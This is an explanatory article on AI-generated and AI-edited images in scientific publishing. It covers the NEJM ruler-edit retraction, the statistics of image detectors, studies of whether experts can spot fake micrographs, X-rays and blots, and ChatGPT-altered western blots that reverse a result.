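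Better image generators make this bias worse. *SciFigDetect* (2026), which introduces a test set for detectors of AI-made scientific figures, describes the output of recent models as near publishable quality. As garbled labels and impossible anatomy become rarer, there could be fewer public scandals even as more figures are generated.

For older kinds of image fault, researchers got around this problem by checking every paper in a field instead of waiting for complaints. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* examined 608 papers and marked 250 as suspicious. Independently of the search, journals had already retracted three of these and corrected eleven, and other people had flagged six on PubPeer. After contacting editors and authors and reconsidering the cases, the researchers cleared seven papers, leaving 243. Relying on existing notices and comments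 would have found only about 20, roughly a twelfth as many.

The same approach won't yet work for generated images. The brain haemorrhage team could point to two matching areas and let others judge, but a well-made generated panel contains no such match. *SciFigDetect* finds that existing detection software, which might otherwise take over the search, falls far short of what is needed for current scientific figures.

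Even a fairly good detector would give a misleading count of AI-generated figures. Suppose 100 of 10,000 published figures are generated, and a detector correctly flags 90% of the generated figures (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the real ones (its specificity). It would flag 90 generated figures and 495 real ones, or 5.85% of the total, when the true share is 1%.

Researchers can correct for this if they know the detector's error rates:

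true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.0085 ÷ 0.85, or the correct 1%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the researchers believed it was 96%, they would estimate 2.2%, and if they believed it was 94%, the formula would give a share below zero. To measure a rate near 1%, they would have to know how often the detector wrongly flags real figures to within a fraction of a percentage point, for the same mixture of blots, micrographs and diagrams that journals publish. They could test the detector on figures from before image generators existed, which are certain not to be AI-generated, though changes in cameras, file compression and drawing software could make its error rate different on newer real figures.

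Even a perfect detector would flag the declared diagrams in *Cancers* and *Molecules* along with any fabricated micrograph, mixing harmless uses with serious ones. A useful count would need to separate explanatory images from primary research images, then establish whether each research image came from a real experiment. Researchers could pick papers at random and ask the authors for raw files, but some honest authors would have lost theirs and others would not reply, so the number of missing files would not equal the number of fakes.

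## The moved ruler in the New England Journal of Medicine, 2026

On 18 April 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published a clinical photograph in which the authors had used an AI tool to reposition a tape measure. The photograph was a primary research image, whereas the rat and the autism bicycle were explanatory images. The authors retracted it eleven days later. Retraction Watch noted that this was the journal's first retraction since 2020, when it and the *Lancet* withdrew papers on Covid-19 treatments that had used data from the company Surgisphere.

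### The patient and the tape measure

Yuling Wang and Xiangdong Mu, of two hospitals in Beijing, wrote the item for "Images in Clinical Medicine", the journal's series of short reports built around a picture. Their patient was an 87-year-old man who had breathed thick smoke from a forest fire for several hours. Gizmodo's *Black Gunk Found in Man's Lungs* (2026) describes the treatment. The man's oxygen was dangerously low and a ventilator helped less than the doctors expected, so they passed a flexible tube with a camera into his airways. They found bronchial casts, rubbery airway plugs made of mucus and other material. They removed the casts with a cryoprobe, an instrument with a freezing tip, and took him off the ventilator three days later. He left hospital after a week and was breathing normally at a check-up two weeks later.

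The photograph showed the black, branching casts with a tape measure above them. A commenter on PubPeer soon called the tape "the biggest giveaway" that AI had made the picture. The commenter read the numbers between 30 and 40 as 1, 3, ?, 4, ?, ?, ?, ?, 9. *Schneider Shorts 8.05.2026* (For Better Science, 2026) quotes a second commenter, who found that some of the small marks did not line up with the main scale and that their number varied from one large mark to the next.

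Mu replied on PubPeer that the tape had been crooked because the doctors took the photograph during an emergency. Mu said they had made a "minor image adjustment" to straighten it, which accidentally made the numbers irregular. Mu apologised for not disclosing the edit and said that NEJM had all the original images and the patient's records. In the retraction notice, the authors described a larger change, writing that they had used AI "to move the ruler to the top of the image" and had not known the journal's policies on image manipulation.

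The journal added a reminder that authors must disclose any use of AI and any change to an image. Manusights' *NEJM's AI Policy*, a guide from a company that sells manuscript checks, summarises a stricter rule from the journal's instructions on figures. Authors may not use generative AI to create, alter, add or remove anything in a scientific or medical image, and editors may request the unprocessed files at any time. Under that rule, disclosing the edit would not have made it acceptable. The guide does not date the rule, and the journal's reminder mentions only disclosure, so it is unclear whether the ban was in force when Wang and Mu submitted their photograph.

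### What the tool did to the picture

Ordinary editing software can move a tape measure by cutting out its pixels, rotating them and pasting them elsewhere. This may blur the numbers slightly, but it can't turn a 2 into a 3 or change how many marks lie between two centimetres. The AI tool must therefore have drawn a new tape modelled on the old one. The new tape was partly right, since it had nine numbers where a real tape has nine, and the 1, 4 and 9 were in the correct places.

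Tangermann's *New England Journal of Medicine Retracts Paper*, on the news site Futurism, includes a longer statement from the authors. They insisted that "the ruler itself was not AI-generated", which may be true of the tape lying beside the casts but is not true of the one in the published picture. They also said that they could easily have used AI to correct the numbers but chose not to, so that everything stayed authentic and traceable. The wrong numbers came from the edit, however, so leaving them in preserved nothing authentic. The choice does count in the authors' favour, because people who set out to deceive the journal would probably have fixed such an obvious fault.

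If the tool drew the ruler's centimetre marks 10% too far apart, a cast 10 centimetres long would appear to measure about 9.1. *Lancet* deputy editor Gustavo Monnerat warned in *The NEJM Retraction and the Rules of AI in Research* that moving a ruler or scale bar can change how readers interpret an image. In this case, the main medical point, that smoke can lead to casts that block the airways, does not depend on the casts' exact length.

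The edit may also have affected the casts, since some editing tools redraw the whole picture. Many of these tools are latent diffusion models. *Synthetic Scientific Image Generation with VAE, GAN, and Diffusion Model Architectures* (2025) explains that such models add and remove noise in a much shorter code instead of in the pixels. An encoder network compresses the picture into this code, and a decoder network turns the edited code back into a picture. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model, reduces a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 values to 16,384. The decoder has to reconstruct the fine detail from those values, even in areas the user didn't ask to change.

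With DiffEdit, one of the methods in the same paper, the user types a description and the program works out which area to change. It removes noise from the picture twice, once guided by the new description and once by the old one or by none, then edits the places where the two results differ.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) provides indirect evidence that such edits leave traces far from the edited object. When the researchers took pictures with AI-generated parts and restored the original fine detail of the background, the accuracy of leading detectors fell to about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The detectors had evidently relied on changes across the whole picture rather than on the generated part.

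Some programs avoid the problem by pasting the original pixels back outside the edited area. The retraction notice doesn't name the tool that Wang and Mu used, so outsiders can't tell whether it does this. The authors may be wrong even if they believe that only the tape changed.

### Whether a correction would have been enough

A Retraction Watch reader thought the edit was an honest mistake and wondered whether a correction with the original photograph would have been more proportionate. There is a good case for a correction. According to Gizmodo, neither the journal nor the authors have said that the clinical findings are inaccurate, and the journal apparently has the original. Corrections were also far more common than retractions among the papers with duplicated images that Bik, Fang and colleagues followed.

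Another reader asked how anyone could trust the images if the authors had used AI to change the scale. This goes too far as a judgement of the authors' character. Tidying a crooked ruler is much less serious than inventing a patient, and the clumsy edit suggests carelessness. But even a careful and honest author can't vouch for the accuracy of an image that a program may have partly redrawn.

Some people already doubted the casts. Social media users cited by Tangermann thought the picture showed too many segments of lung. A Retraction Watch reader found the colour too even and doubted that doctors could have pulled such intact branches from a living patient. That reader had not been able to read the paywalled article and did not know whether the picture came from an autopsy. The original photograph could quickly settle these guesses, but the authors declined to send it to Tangermann because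 NEJM already had it. The retraction notice does not say whether anyone at the journal compared the two versions.

The argument about lost trust is therefore stronger for readers than for editors. Readers have only the published picture, so after one undisclosed AI edit they can't tell which other parts are real. An editor with the original can check. NEJM was right to withdraw the picture, since it contained a tape measure that never existed. But the retraction also removed the case report, and readers still don't know whether the casts looked as they did in the photograph. If the original shows the same casts, the journal could have answered that question by publishing it with either a correction or a retraction.

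### Where measurement ends and prediction begins

Researchers also use AI on real images for more acceptable purposes than tidying a ruler, and much of this processing happens before they see the picture. Even without AI, about two-thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are calculated rather than measured. Each point on a typical camera sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the camera measures one colour there and calculates the other two from neighbouring points. This rarely worries anyone, because the calculation uses only light from the same scene. Trained software also uses what it has learned about how other pictures usually look.

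**Denoising** removes the random speckle that appears in dim or hurried images. The simplest method averages neighbouring pixels. A neural network instead learns from pairs of noisy and clean images which clean picture most likely lies behind a noisy one. In the simplest mathematical case, where both the noise and the range of plausible true values follow a bell curve, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is:

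output = w × measured value + (1 − w) × expected value

w = s² ÷ (s² + n²)

Here *s* is the typical spread of true values around the expected value, and *n* is the typical size of the noise. Training pushes a real network towards the same compromise, though the network does not apply this formula directly. With little noise, *w* is close to 1 and the output follows the measurement. As the noise grows, *w* falls and the output moves towards the value expected from the training images.

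Suppose a faint spot in a micrograph has a measured brightness of 140, but the value expected from the training images is 100, the brightness of plain background. If the noise *n* equals *s*, the output is 120 and the spot is half as prominent. If *n* is three times *s*, *w* is 0.1, the output is 104, and the spot has almost vanished. The calculation can also add a spot that the microscope did not record. If the measurement is 100 but similar training images usually had a spot of 140 there, the output with *w* at 0.1 is 136.

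**Upscaling** makes a small image larger. Enlarging it four times in each direction produces sixteen pixels for every measured one. The measured pixel roughly determines the average of the sixteen but not their arrangement. One thick fibre and two thin ones side by side can have the same average, and the program will draw whichever was more common in similar training images. The result may look perfectly sharp, which makes it easy to mistake for a better measurement.

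**Inpainting** means filling in a marked area of an image. If the program discards what was there, *w* in the formula is zero throughout that area. The surrounding pixels guide the result but contain no direct record of what was in the gap. If the authors had removed the crooked tape this way, the program would have had to invent whatever lay beneath it.

**Automatic phone-camera processing** may combine several of these steps without the user's knowledge. A phone typically takes a burst of frames, lines them up and merges them, then reduces noise, adjusts brightness and sharpens edges. Merging mostly improves the measurement because random noise averages out, but other steps can replace what was measured. Kaptur's *The Line We Haven't Drawn*, a blog post about press photography, says that phones enhance skin, replace skies and sometimes swap in a more pleasing facial expression without the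 user asking.

Several of Retraction Watch's readers raised this possibility. One thought that a phone might have altered the casts as well, although nobody has reported what camera the doctors used. Another considered colour correction and focus enhancement fundamentally different from what Wang and Mu did. That distinction is fair for most pictures, but it is less clear when the detail in question is faint, because a denoiser can erase a dim spot as completely as painting over it would.

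There is no single step at which pixels stop being measured. In denoising, the change is gradual and can vary across an image, since bright areas usually have less noise relative to their signal. Upscaling keeps some measured information about each small block but predicts the detail within it. Of these steps, only inpainting has a clear boundary, and readers can't see it unless the authors mark it.

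### Restored scans and virtual stains

In medical imaging, a hallucination is a plausible structure that software adds to an image. *HalluGen* (2025) studies hallucinations in restored magnetic resonance scans. Examples with known errors are hard to collect, so the researchers built a system that deliberately produces realistic hallucinations and labels the affected patches of each scan. In their tests, existing measures of image quality failed to detect these hallucinations.

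A measure that averages the error over a whole scan can miss a small hallucination. An invented spot of 10 by 10 pixels takes up 0.04% of a 512 by 512 scan, so it will barely change the average, even if a doctor would read it as a lesion. The researchers' own measure gives more weight to the places where the restored scan differs most from the true one, and it was more sensitive to hallucinations.

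That measure requires a true scan for comparison, which a hospital or journal usually doesn't have, so the team also trained detectors that need only the restored scan. The detectors were trained on deliberate errors, but they also worked on errors made by real restoration software. The evidence covers only magnetic resonance images. The detectors' performance in uniform areas is less certain because the system had difficulty creating hallucinations there.

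Virtual staining carries a similar risk. Pathologists normally dye thin slices of tissue so that cell nuclei and other structures stand out. Virtual staining software takes an image of undyed tissue and predicts the colours the dye would have produced. Many such programs are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The first network is trained to produce images that the second classifies as real, which rewards convincing images of stained tissue, but these may still show a nucleus where the patient has none. Developers can reduce the risk by training on pairs of images of the same slice before and after dyeing, because the training then also penalises each misplaced structure.

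### The Berkeley Lab evaluation

Zineb Sordo and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory examined the gap between realism and accuracy more broadly in *Synthetic Scientific Image Generation with VAE, GAN, and Diffusion Model Architectures*. They compared several kinds of image generator on X-ray scans of the interior of rocks, similar scans of composite fibres, and high-resolution images of plant roots. They scored the results with four standard measures and asked specialists in materials science and biology to judge them.

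SSIM compares the structure of two images, and LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from them. FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, and CLIPScore rates how well an image matches a written description. None of these measures directly tests whether the pores in a rock could connect as shown or whether a root could branch that way. The team found that the scores did not adequately capture scientific relevance and concluded that experts still had to check the images.

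StyleGAN, a GAN from the chip company Nvidia, produced images with high visual quality and coherent structure. DALL-E 2, a diffusion model from OpenAI, produced very realistic pictures when asked to fill in or vary an image, but generally struggled to combine realism with scientific accuracy. According to Berkeley Lab's summary, the team trained StyleGAN from scratch but used other models as their makers had trained them. The difference may therefore come partly from the training images, and it doesn't show that GANs are inherently more faithful. DALL-E 2 also dates from 2022, and newer generators produce much better pictures. Better training can make an invented root look more plausible, but it can't provide measurements of a real root that nobody photographed.

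Experts may not be a dependable safeguard either. Peter Andeer, a biologist and co-author of the evaluation, said that he and several colleagues had failed to pick out the real root images from sets that included generated ones. Andeer gave no numbers, so this evidence is anecdotal. The task also differed from the expert validation that the team recommended. A biologist might notice an impossible branching pattern but be unable to tell that a root with a possible shape was generated.

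### Gu's objection to the yes-or-no question

The first PubPeer commenter on the casts wrote that the photograph appeared to be AI-generated. If the authors' account is true, the tape was AI-generated but the casts were not. Jinjin Gu, a computer scientist at the research institute INSAIT, discusses such mixed cases in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026). When someone uses AI to denoise, upscale, relight or partly inpaint a real photograph, Gu argues, asking whether the entire image is AI-generated becomes "an ill-defined binary question".

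Whether an image is AI-generated is clear at the extremes. A micrograph that a program produced from a written prompt is generated, and an untouched file from a microscope is not. For cases in between, the share of pixels a model changed is a poor guide to the damage. Light denoising may alter every pixel in a micrograph without affecting any conclusion, while replacing one band in a western blot may alter 1% of the pixels and reverse the result.

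Detection software has the same difficulty. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) ranked 50,000 real pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection, by its detector's score. The pictures scored as most likely fake included a blurred, low-resolution photograph of a brown bear and a painting of a cat. The researchers concluded that the score reflects how unusual an image's fine texture is compared with that of clean real photographs, whether a generator or ordinary processing caused the difference. A high score for a compressed or heavily denoised micrograph may therefore mean only that the image has lost its natural grain.

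Gu also separates AI use from misconduct. A disclosed AI-generated illustration may be legitimate, while a photograph edited by conventional means may be seriously misleading. A detector can't establish what the author intended. Publishers already make some allowance for this. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, for example, exempts AI that is part of the imaging method. Gu would use a detector to choose which images to examine more closely, never as the sole basis for an accusation, and would have investigators ask where the image came from and what was done to it. For the bronchial casts, the best place to start is the photograph that the authors say they have already sent to NEJM.

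## Invented nanomaterials and tests of whether experts can spot fakes

Readers noticed the false tape measure in the *New England Journal of Medicine* because they knew which numbers belong on a tape, but they don't know what a newly invented material should look like. In *The rising danger of AI-generated images in nanomaterials science*, a comment in *Nature Nanotechnology*, Davydiuk, Krieg and colleagues (2025) presented microscope images of four materials that don't exist, which they named nano-puffs, nano-cheetos, nano-dragon's teeth and nano D12s. The nano-cheetos are twisted tubes that look like the puffed corn snack.

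Nadiia Davydiuk, a PhD researcher in Dresden, made the pictures with simple ChatGPT prompts to show the group's leader, Quinn Besford, what AI could do. Besford told Chemistry World that the result was a shock. Neither Besford nor Matthew Faria of the University of Melbourne could tell the pictures from real ones. Besford and Faria later led the comment, with contributions from nanomaterials scientists, journal editors, AI experts and image sleuths, according to a press release from the Leibniz Institute of Polymer Research Dresden, *The Rising Danger of AI-Generated Images in Nanomaterials Science* (2025).

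The names are a joke, but publishing such a picture as real would be fabricating evidence. Nanoscientists use micrographs to establish the size, shape and uniformity of particles, so a micrograph may be the main evidence that a new particle looks as its makers claim. Readers could tell that the rat's anatomy was wrong because they knew what a rat looks like, but they can't check a particle they have never seen in the same way.

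### The survey of 250 scientists

The team also imitated images from three standard instruments: an atomic force microscope, which traces a surface with a very fine tip; a transmission electron microscope, which sends a beam of electrons through a thin sample; and a scanning version, which does so point by point. *Data integrity in materials science in the era of AI* (Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen, 2025) reports that the fakes took less than an hour to make with commercially available tools. The team then tested 250 scientists with six real images and six similar-looking fakes.

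Accounts differ on what each participant saw. According to a caption in Chemistry World, the scientists looked at pairs of images and identified the real one. CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter (2025), co-author Wolfgang Parak's research cluster in Hamburg, reports that each participant saw either the real image or the AI-generated version and answered "real", "fake" or "unsure". The Hamburg account is probably right, since it comes from a co-author's institution and an "unsure" option makes more sense for single images. In that case, the images would have been paired only to present the results in print.

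For most of the six pairs, the scientists answered correctly 40–51% of the time. Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen add that they found no significant difference in how well the scientists identified the real and fake images in four pairs, using a chi-squared test, which checks whether answers differ by more than chance would explain. The other two pairs did show a difference. The Hamburg cluster summarises that the scientists could not tell real images from "most" of the fakes, so they may have recognised one or two.

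The "unsure" option makes it harder to compare these results with 50%, though they are usually described as no better than guessing. If a tenth of participants choose "unsure" and the rest guess at random, only about 45% will be correct. A score of 40–51% could therefore reflect pure guessing or a slight ability to tell the images apart.

The survey could also have missed a moderate ability to spot fakes. If half of the 250 scientists saw each version, about 125 people judged each image, and a gap of less than roughly 12 percentage points would not be statistically significant. For example, scientists might have called a real image real 55% of the time and its fake counterpart real 45% of the time, and the test would not have found a significant difference. The survey is good evidence that the scientists were bad at the task, but not that the images were indistinguishable.

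It also covered only micrographs. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (Reeves-McLaren, 2026) cites it as showing that experts can't recognise fake "characterization data", but that term includes every kind of measurement used to identify a material, and six pairs of micrographs can't support so broad a claim.

### Why readers accept real images and miss fakes

A single accuracy figure combines the ability to recognise fakes with the ability to accept real images. Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately in *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, using images of dyed mouse kidney slices. In an online test, 816 people, mostly undergraduates at German universities, judged eight real images and eight made with Stable Diffusion. They saw one image at a time and knew that some were fake, but not how many.

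The 290 participants who had never seen such tissue were correct 54.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the 526 who had some experience with it. The paper calls the second group experts, although they were students. Ten people in that group classified all 16 images correctly, over five times as many as would be expected if everyone in the group had the same ability. Each group did about equally well on real and fake images.

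Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, showed four radiologists 320 real chest X-rays of patients with disease and 1,280 AI-generated ones, one at a time and in random order. The radiologists had between 4 and 20 years of experience and did not know how many images were fake. They correctly identified 92.4% of the real X-rays (the specificity) and 45.0% of the fakes (the sensitivity).

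Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people make uncertain judgements, explains how both figures can be true. Each image makes the reader more or less suspicious, and the reader calls it fake only if that suspicion passes a threshold. A reader with a high threshold rarely calls a real image fake but also accepts fakes that look only slightly odd. At the extreme, a reader who calls every image real has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

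The theory also gives a way to separate a reader's ability from the threshold. Suppose that suspicion follows a bell curve for real images and another of equal width for fakes. The distance between the centres of the curves, *d*, measures how well the reader can tell the two apart:

d = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A reader who can't see any difference has a *d* of 0, whatever the threshold.

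For the radiologists, *z*(92.4%) is 1.43 and *z*(45.0%) is −0.13, so *d* is 1.3. Their threshold was 1.43 above the centre of the real images, which is also above the centre of the fakes, so they missed more than half of the fakes. With a threshold midway between the two centres, they would have recognised about 74% of the fakes, but they would also have mistaken 26% of the real X-rays for fakes instead of 7.6%.

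Two other medical studies show why specificity alone is a poor measure of ability. In *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images*, Sodmann, Weber and colleagues (2026) tested 53 endoscopists from 14 countries on 20 real and 20 generated pictures of growths in the colon. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists judged 75 real and 75 generated MRI scans of patients with pituitary tumours. The table gives the *d* implied by each study's results. These values are rough because they pool readers with different thresholds.

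| Images and readers | Sensitivity | Specificity | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse kidney, students new to such images | 55% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Mouse kidney, students with experience | 69% | 69% | 1.0 |
| Chest X-rays, 4 radiologists | 45% | 92% | 1.3 |
| Colon growths, 53 endoscopists | 66% | 80% | 1.3 |
| Pituitary tumour scans, 2 neuroradiologists | 19% | 82% | 0.0 |

The endoscopists and the neuroradiologists correctly judged about the same share of real images as real. But the neuroradiologists also called nearly all the fakes real, and showed no ability to distinguish them from real images. The radiologists were about as good overall as the endoscopists at telling real images from fakes, although they missed many more fakes.

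### What makes a fake harder to recognise

Fakes are more convincing when the generator starts from a real image. Wang and colleagues made half of their fakes from written descriptions alone. For the other half, they also gave the generator a normal X-ray from a patient of the same sex and similar age and asked it to add the disease. The radiologists identified 56.1% of the first group as fake and 34.0% of the second. A real X-ray already contains the ribs, lungs and grain, so the generator has less to create. The result is closer to an AI-edited image than to a wholly generated one. This method is probably the easier one for a dishonest researcher, who already has plenty of real images from the laboratory.

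Even a few real training images can help a forger make convincing fakes. Hartung and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion to kidney tissue using either 3 or 15 real images. Participants identified fakes from the 3-image version more easily than real images, but did worse on fakes from the 15-image version. A forger could easily use hundreds of images, generate many fakes and publish only the best one.

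Fakes can be much easier to recognize beside a real image. Wang and colleagues took the X-ray-based fakes that each radiologist had missed and showed them again next to a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake in 79.1% of pairs for OpenAI's generator and 84.4% for Google's, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores ranged from 61% to 98%. With pairs, readers don't have to decide how suspicious an image must look before they call it fake, because they have to choose one of the two. Pairing also makes small differences in texture easier to notice.

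Experts can fail to spot fakes even when they see them beside real images. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) describes a side-by-side test with 11 experts, some in microscopy and some in machine learning. The images showed microtubules, thin protein filaments found in cells, and each fake copied the layout of the filaments in a real image. The experts could not reliably tell the real images from the fakes. If the nanomaterials survey did use pairs, as Chemistry World says, its result would be more like this one.

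How often experts spot fakes also depends on the generator. The radiologists recognised as fake 50.7% of the X-rays from Google's generator and 39.4% of those from OpenAI's. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists recognised almost every picture from CycleGAN, an older type of generator, but mistook more than three-quarters of those from a diffusion model for real pictures or altered copies of real ones. These results go out of date as companies release new versions, so the 2024 kidney study probably overstates how well students would do against current generators.

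Mixing good and bad fakes can distort a test, because the crude ones make the better ones look real by comparison. Sodmann and colleagues used a single generator to avoid this. They cite an earlier study that mixed fakes from three programs. One reader in that study accepted 90% of the best program's fakes as real, and another accepted 82%.

Detection also depends on what the image shows. The radiologists spotted 55.2% of the generated X-rays showing a collapsed lung but only 39.1% of those showing pneumonia. A collapsed lung often appears as a fine line where the lung has pulled away from the chest wall, and Wang and colleagues suspect that generators have trouble drawing this line and the lung texture beside it. Pneumonia usually looks like a hazy patch, which has fewer details for a generator to get wrong. The same may be true of western blots, whose bands look like simple smudges. In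 *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, 24 PhD-level readers averaged 50.5% on a mixture of blots and tumour photographs.

### Experience and training

In the kidney study, having seen similar tissue before helped considerably, but further experience in a specialty does not seem to add much. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a 2026 study of 17 radiologists with up to 40 years of experience. Their years of practice did not correlate with accuracy, although bone and joint specialists did better than the others. Among the endoscopists, the 46 who had performed over 1,000 colonoscopies were less accurate than the seven who had performed fewer, though seven people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

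In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists four images of faces with vitiligo, a disease that causes pale patches of skin. Three were real photographs and one was generated by ChatGPT. Eight of the nine residents, who were still in training, recognised the fake, but only eight of the 22 experienced dermatologists did. All three leading vitiligo specialists in the experienced group missed it.

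The fake contained an error that a specialist could have caught. Hair often turns white where vitiligo has removed the skin's colour, but the man in the picture had dark eyebrows and stubble growing from pale skin. All three leading specialists pointed this out after learning that the picture was fake. None of the residents did, mentioning odd texture or a general impression instead. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the specialists recognised the disease at a glance and never asked whether the picture was real.

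The researchers' own figures don't fit this explanation very well. The experienced dermatologists were suspicious enough, since the reported accuracy rates imply that they called 40 of 66 real photographs (61%) fake, compared with 36% for the actual fake. The real photographs came from a stock-photo site, a news feature and a patient-information page, and the researchers did not match their lighting or resolution. Some may have looked less like clinical photographs than the fake did.

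The study used only one fake, so it can't show whether experience is a handicap or whether this particular picture happened to mislead experienced doctors. The residents were also younger, so they may have been more used to AI-generated pictures. If one more resident had missed the fake, the difference between the groups would not have met the study's threshold for significance.

Practice at recognising fakes may help more than knowledge of the subject. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), an expert spent 30 minutes showing US intelligence analysts the telltale patterns in 50 generated images, along with seven real ones for comparison. The analysts became better at telling the two apart. The images were not scientific, and nobody knows how long such lessons stay useful as generators improve.

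Mickael Tordjman, who led the study of 17 radiologists, told RSNA that the warning signs of a fake X-ray are bones that are too smooth, lungs that are too symmetrical and fractures that are too clean. In nanoscience, Besford and Faria's team complains, journals and reviewers press authors for perfect pictures, so an image that looks too perfect would be a poor warning sign there.

### How peer review differs from these tests

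Participants in most of these studies knew they were looking for fakes, but peer reviewers usually aren't looking for them. Tordjman's team tested what difference this makes. They first had 17 radiologists, who did not know the study's purpose, rate the technical quality of X-rays that included ChatGPT fakes. When then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% of the radiologists, apparently seven of the 17, brought up AI-generated images on their own. Once told about the fakes, they classified an average of 75% of images correctly. The difference between the two percentages does not measure the effect of the warning, because one is a share of radiologists and the other is a share of their judgements.

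Fakes are also much rarer in journals than in any of these tests. In the chest X-ray study, 80% of the images were fake, so 96% of the radiologists' "fake" verdicts were correct. If only 1% of 10,000 published images were fake, reviewers who performed as the radiologists did would correctly flag 45 fakes and wrongly flag about 750 real images. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged images that are fake, would be about 6%.

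If a paper had 20 genuine images and a reviewer judged each one independently with the radiologists' false-alarm rate, the reviewer would have a 79% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. To avoid accusing honest authors, the reviewer would have to raise the threshold for flagging an image, and would then miss even more than 55% of the fakes.

Hartung and colleagues note that a paper often combines several techniques, so its reviewers may not be experts in the one that supposedly produced a fake image. They also concede that an experienced pathologist might do better than the students in their study. Reviewers can spend longer on each image than the participants, who typically took about seven seconds, but it is unclear how much this would help. Participants were slower when they answered incorrectly, probably because those images were harder.

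None of these studies involved submitting a paper with generated images to a journal, so they measure how well people recognise fakes rather than how often fakes pass peer review. They do show that reviewers can't tell that an image is real just by looking at it. But reviewers can also check whether micrographs supposedly taken from one sample agree with each other and with the reported measurements, and they can ask for the raw files, which Davydiuk and colleagues want authors to publish with every paper.

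## Western blots and tumour photographs altered to reverse a result

A dishonest researcher may have a real image that shows a result they don't want. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, published in October 2026, Shuhang Luo and colleagues at hospitals in Beijing and Lanzhou used ChatGPT to alter such images to show the opposite result. The 24 scientists who judged the images did no better than guessing, and the best of three public detectors performed only moderately well.

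### The altered images and their readers

Luo's team collected 52 authentic images from 16 published studies. Some were western blots, and the others showed xenograft tumours, which researchers grow by implanting tumour cells, usually human ones, under the skin of mice. Researchers typically remove the tumours after a few weeks and photograph them in rows, so that readers can see whether the treated ones are smaller. The conclusion depends on a simple comparison of how dark the bands are in a blot, or how large the tumours are in a photograph.

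The team used ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI had introduced in April 2026, to make a version of each image that looked like the original but showed the opposite result. For example, if a drug made a band paler in the real blot, the altered blot would show the band getting darker. The team did not retouch the output.

The readers were active peer reviewers with doctorates and more than five years' experience in urology, oncology or molecular biology. They knew these kinds of images well but received no forensic training. They recognised 38.5% of the altered images (the sensitivity) and accepted 61.5% of the real ones (the specificity). Because they called the same share of altered and real images fake (38.5%), their *d*, the measure of ability used for the radiologists and endoscopists, was zero. Their average accuracy was 50.5%.

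The readers differed much more in how readily they called an image altered than in how accurately they judged images overall. The standard deviation was 18.9 percentage points for sensitivity and 17.7 for specificity, but only 6.9 for accuracy. If sensitivity and specificity had varied independently, the standard deviation for accuracy would have been about 13 points. Readers who caught more of the altered images must therefore have tended to reject more real ones too.

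The team made an average of five to ten attempts per image and discarded the failures, so the results don't show how often someone could convincingly reverse a given image. A forger would discard failures too, which makes the selection fairly realistic. But if the researchers judged success by eye, every image in the test had already passed one human inspection, which would lower the readers' scores.

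The set was also small and not very varied. It contained about three images per source study, and images from one laboratory often share a camera and a style. The results may not apply to micrographs or medical scans. Luo and colleagues also caution against treating the readers' pooled answers as independent, because each person judged many images.

The lack of forensic training matches ordinary peer review, but a journal's image specialist or an experienced sleuth might do better.

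### Three public detectors

The team gave the same images to three general-purpose web detectors. Users upload a picture and receive a score, usually a percentage, meant to be the probability that AI made it. According to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), Illuminarty also highlights suspicious regions and can suggest which model was used. Luo and colleagues chose the three detectors because they are easy for the public to use, although their makers designed them mainly for ordinary pictures.

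AI or Not had an AUC of 0.790 (95% confidence interval 0.695 to 0.885), "Is It AI?" had 0.733, and Illuminarty had 0.485, which is no better than guessing. The difference between AI or Not and "Is It AI?" was not statistically significant.

An AUC of 0.790 means that the detector gives a random altered image a higher score than a random real one 79% of the time. A journal, however, has to judge each image on its own, so it must choose a score above which it will investigate. If the scores of real and altered images follow bell curves of equal width, this AUC corresponds to a *d* of about 1.1. A journal willing to question 10% of real images would then catch about 44% of the altered ones, and one willing to question only 1% would catch about 12%. Luo and colleagues likewise found no threshold that they considered suitable for routine use.

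### Why reversing a result differs from inventing one

*AI-enabled image fraud in scientific publications*, a 2022 article, distinguishes fabricating images from falsifying existing ones, and counts both as severe misconduct. A fabricated blot gives no evidence for the paper's claim, though the claim may still be true. Someone who alters a real blot to reverse its result already has evidence against the claim, so if the experiment was sound, the published conclusion is probably false.

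A reversed result is also harder to expose through laboratory records. Investigators who suspect an invented experiment may find that nobody bought the mice or ordered the antibody, but when only the result was reversed, the experiment took place and the orders and notebook dates would be genuine. The strongest evidence against the author would be the original image and any measurements taken from it, which is one reason Luo and colleagues want journals to require uncropped originals at submission.

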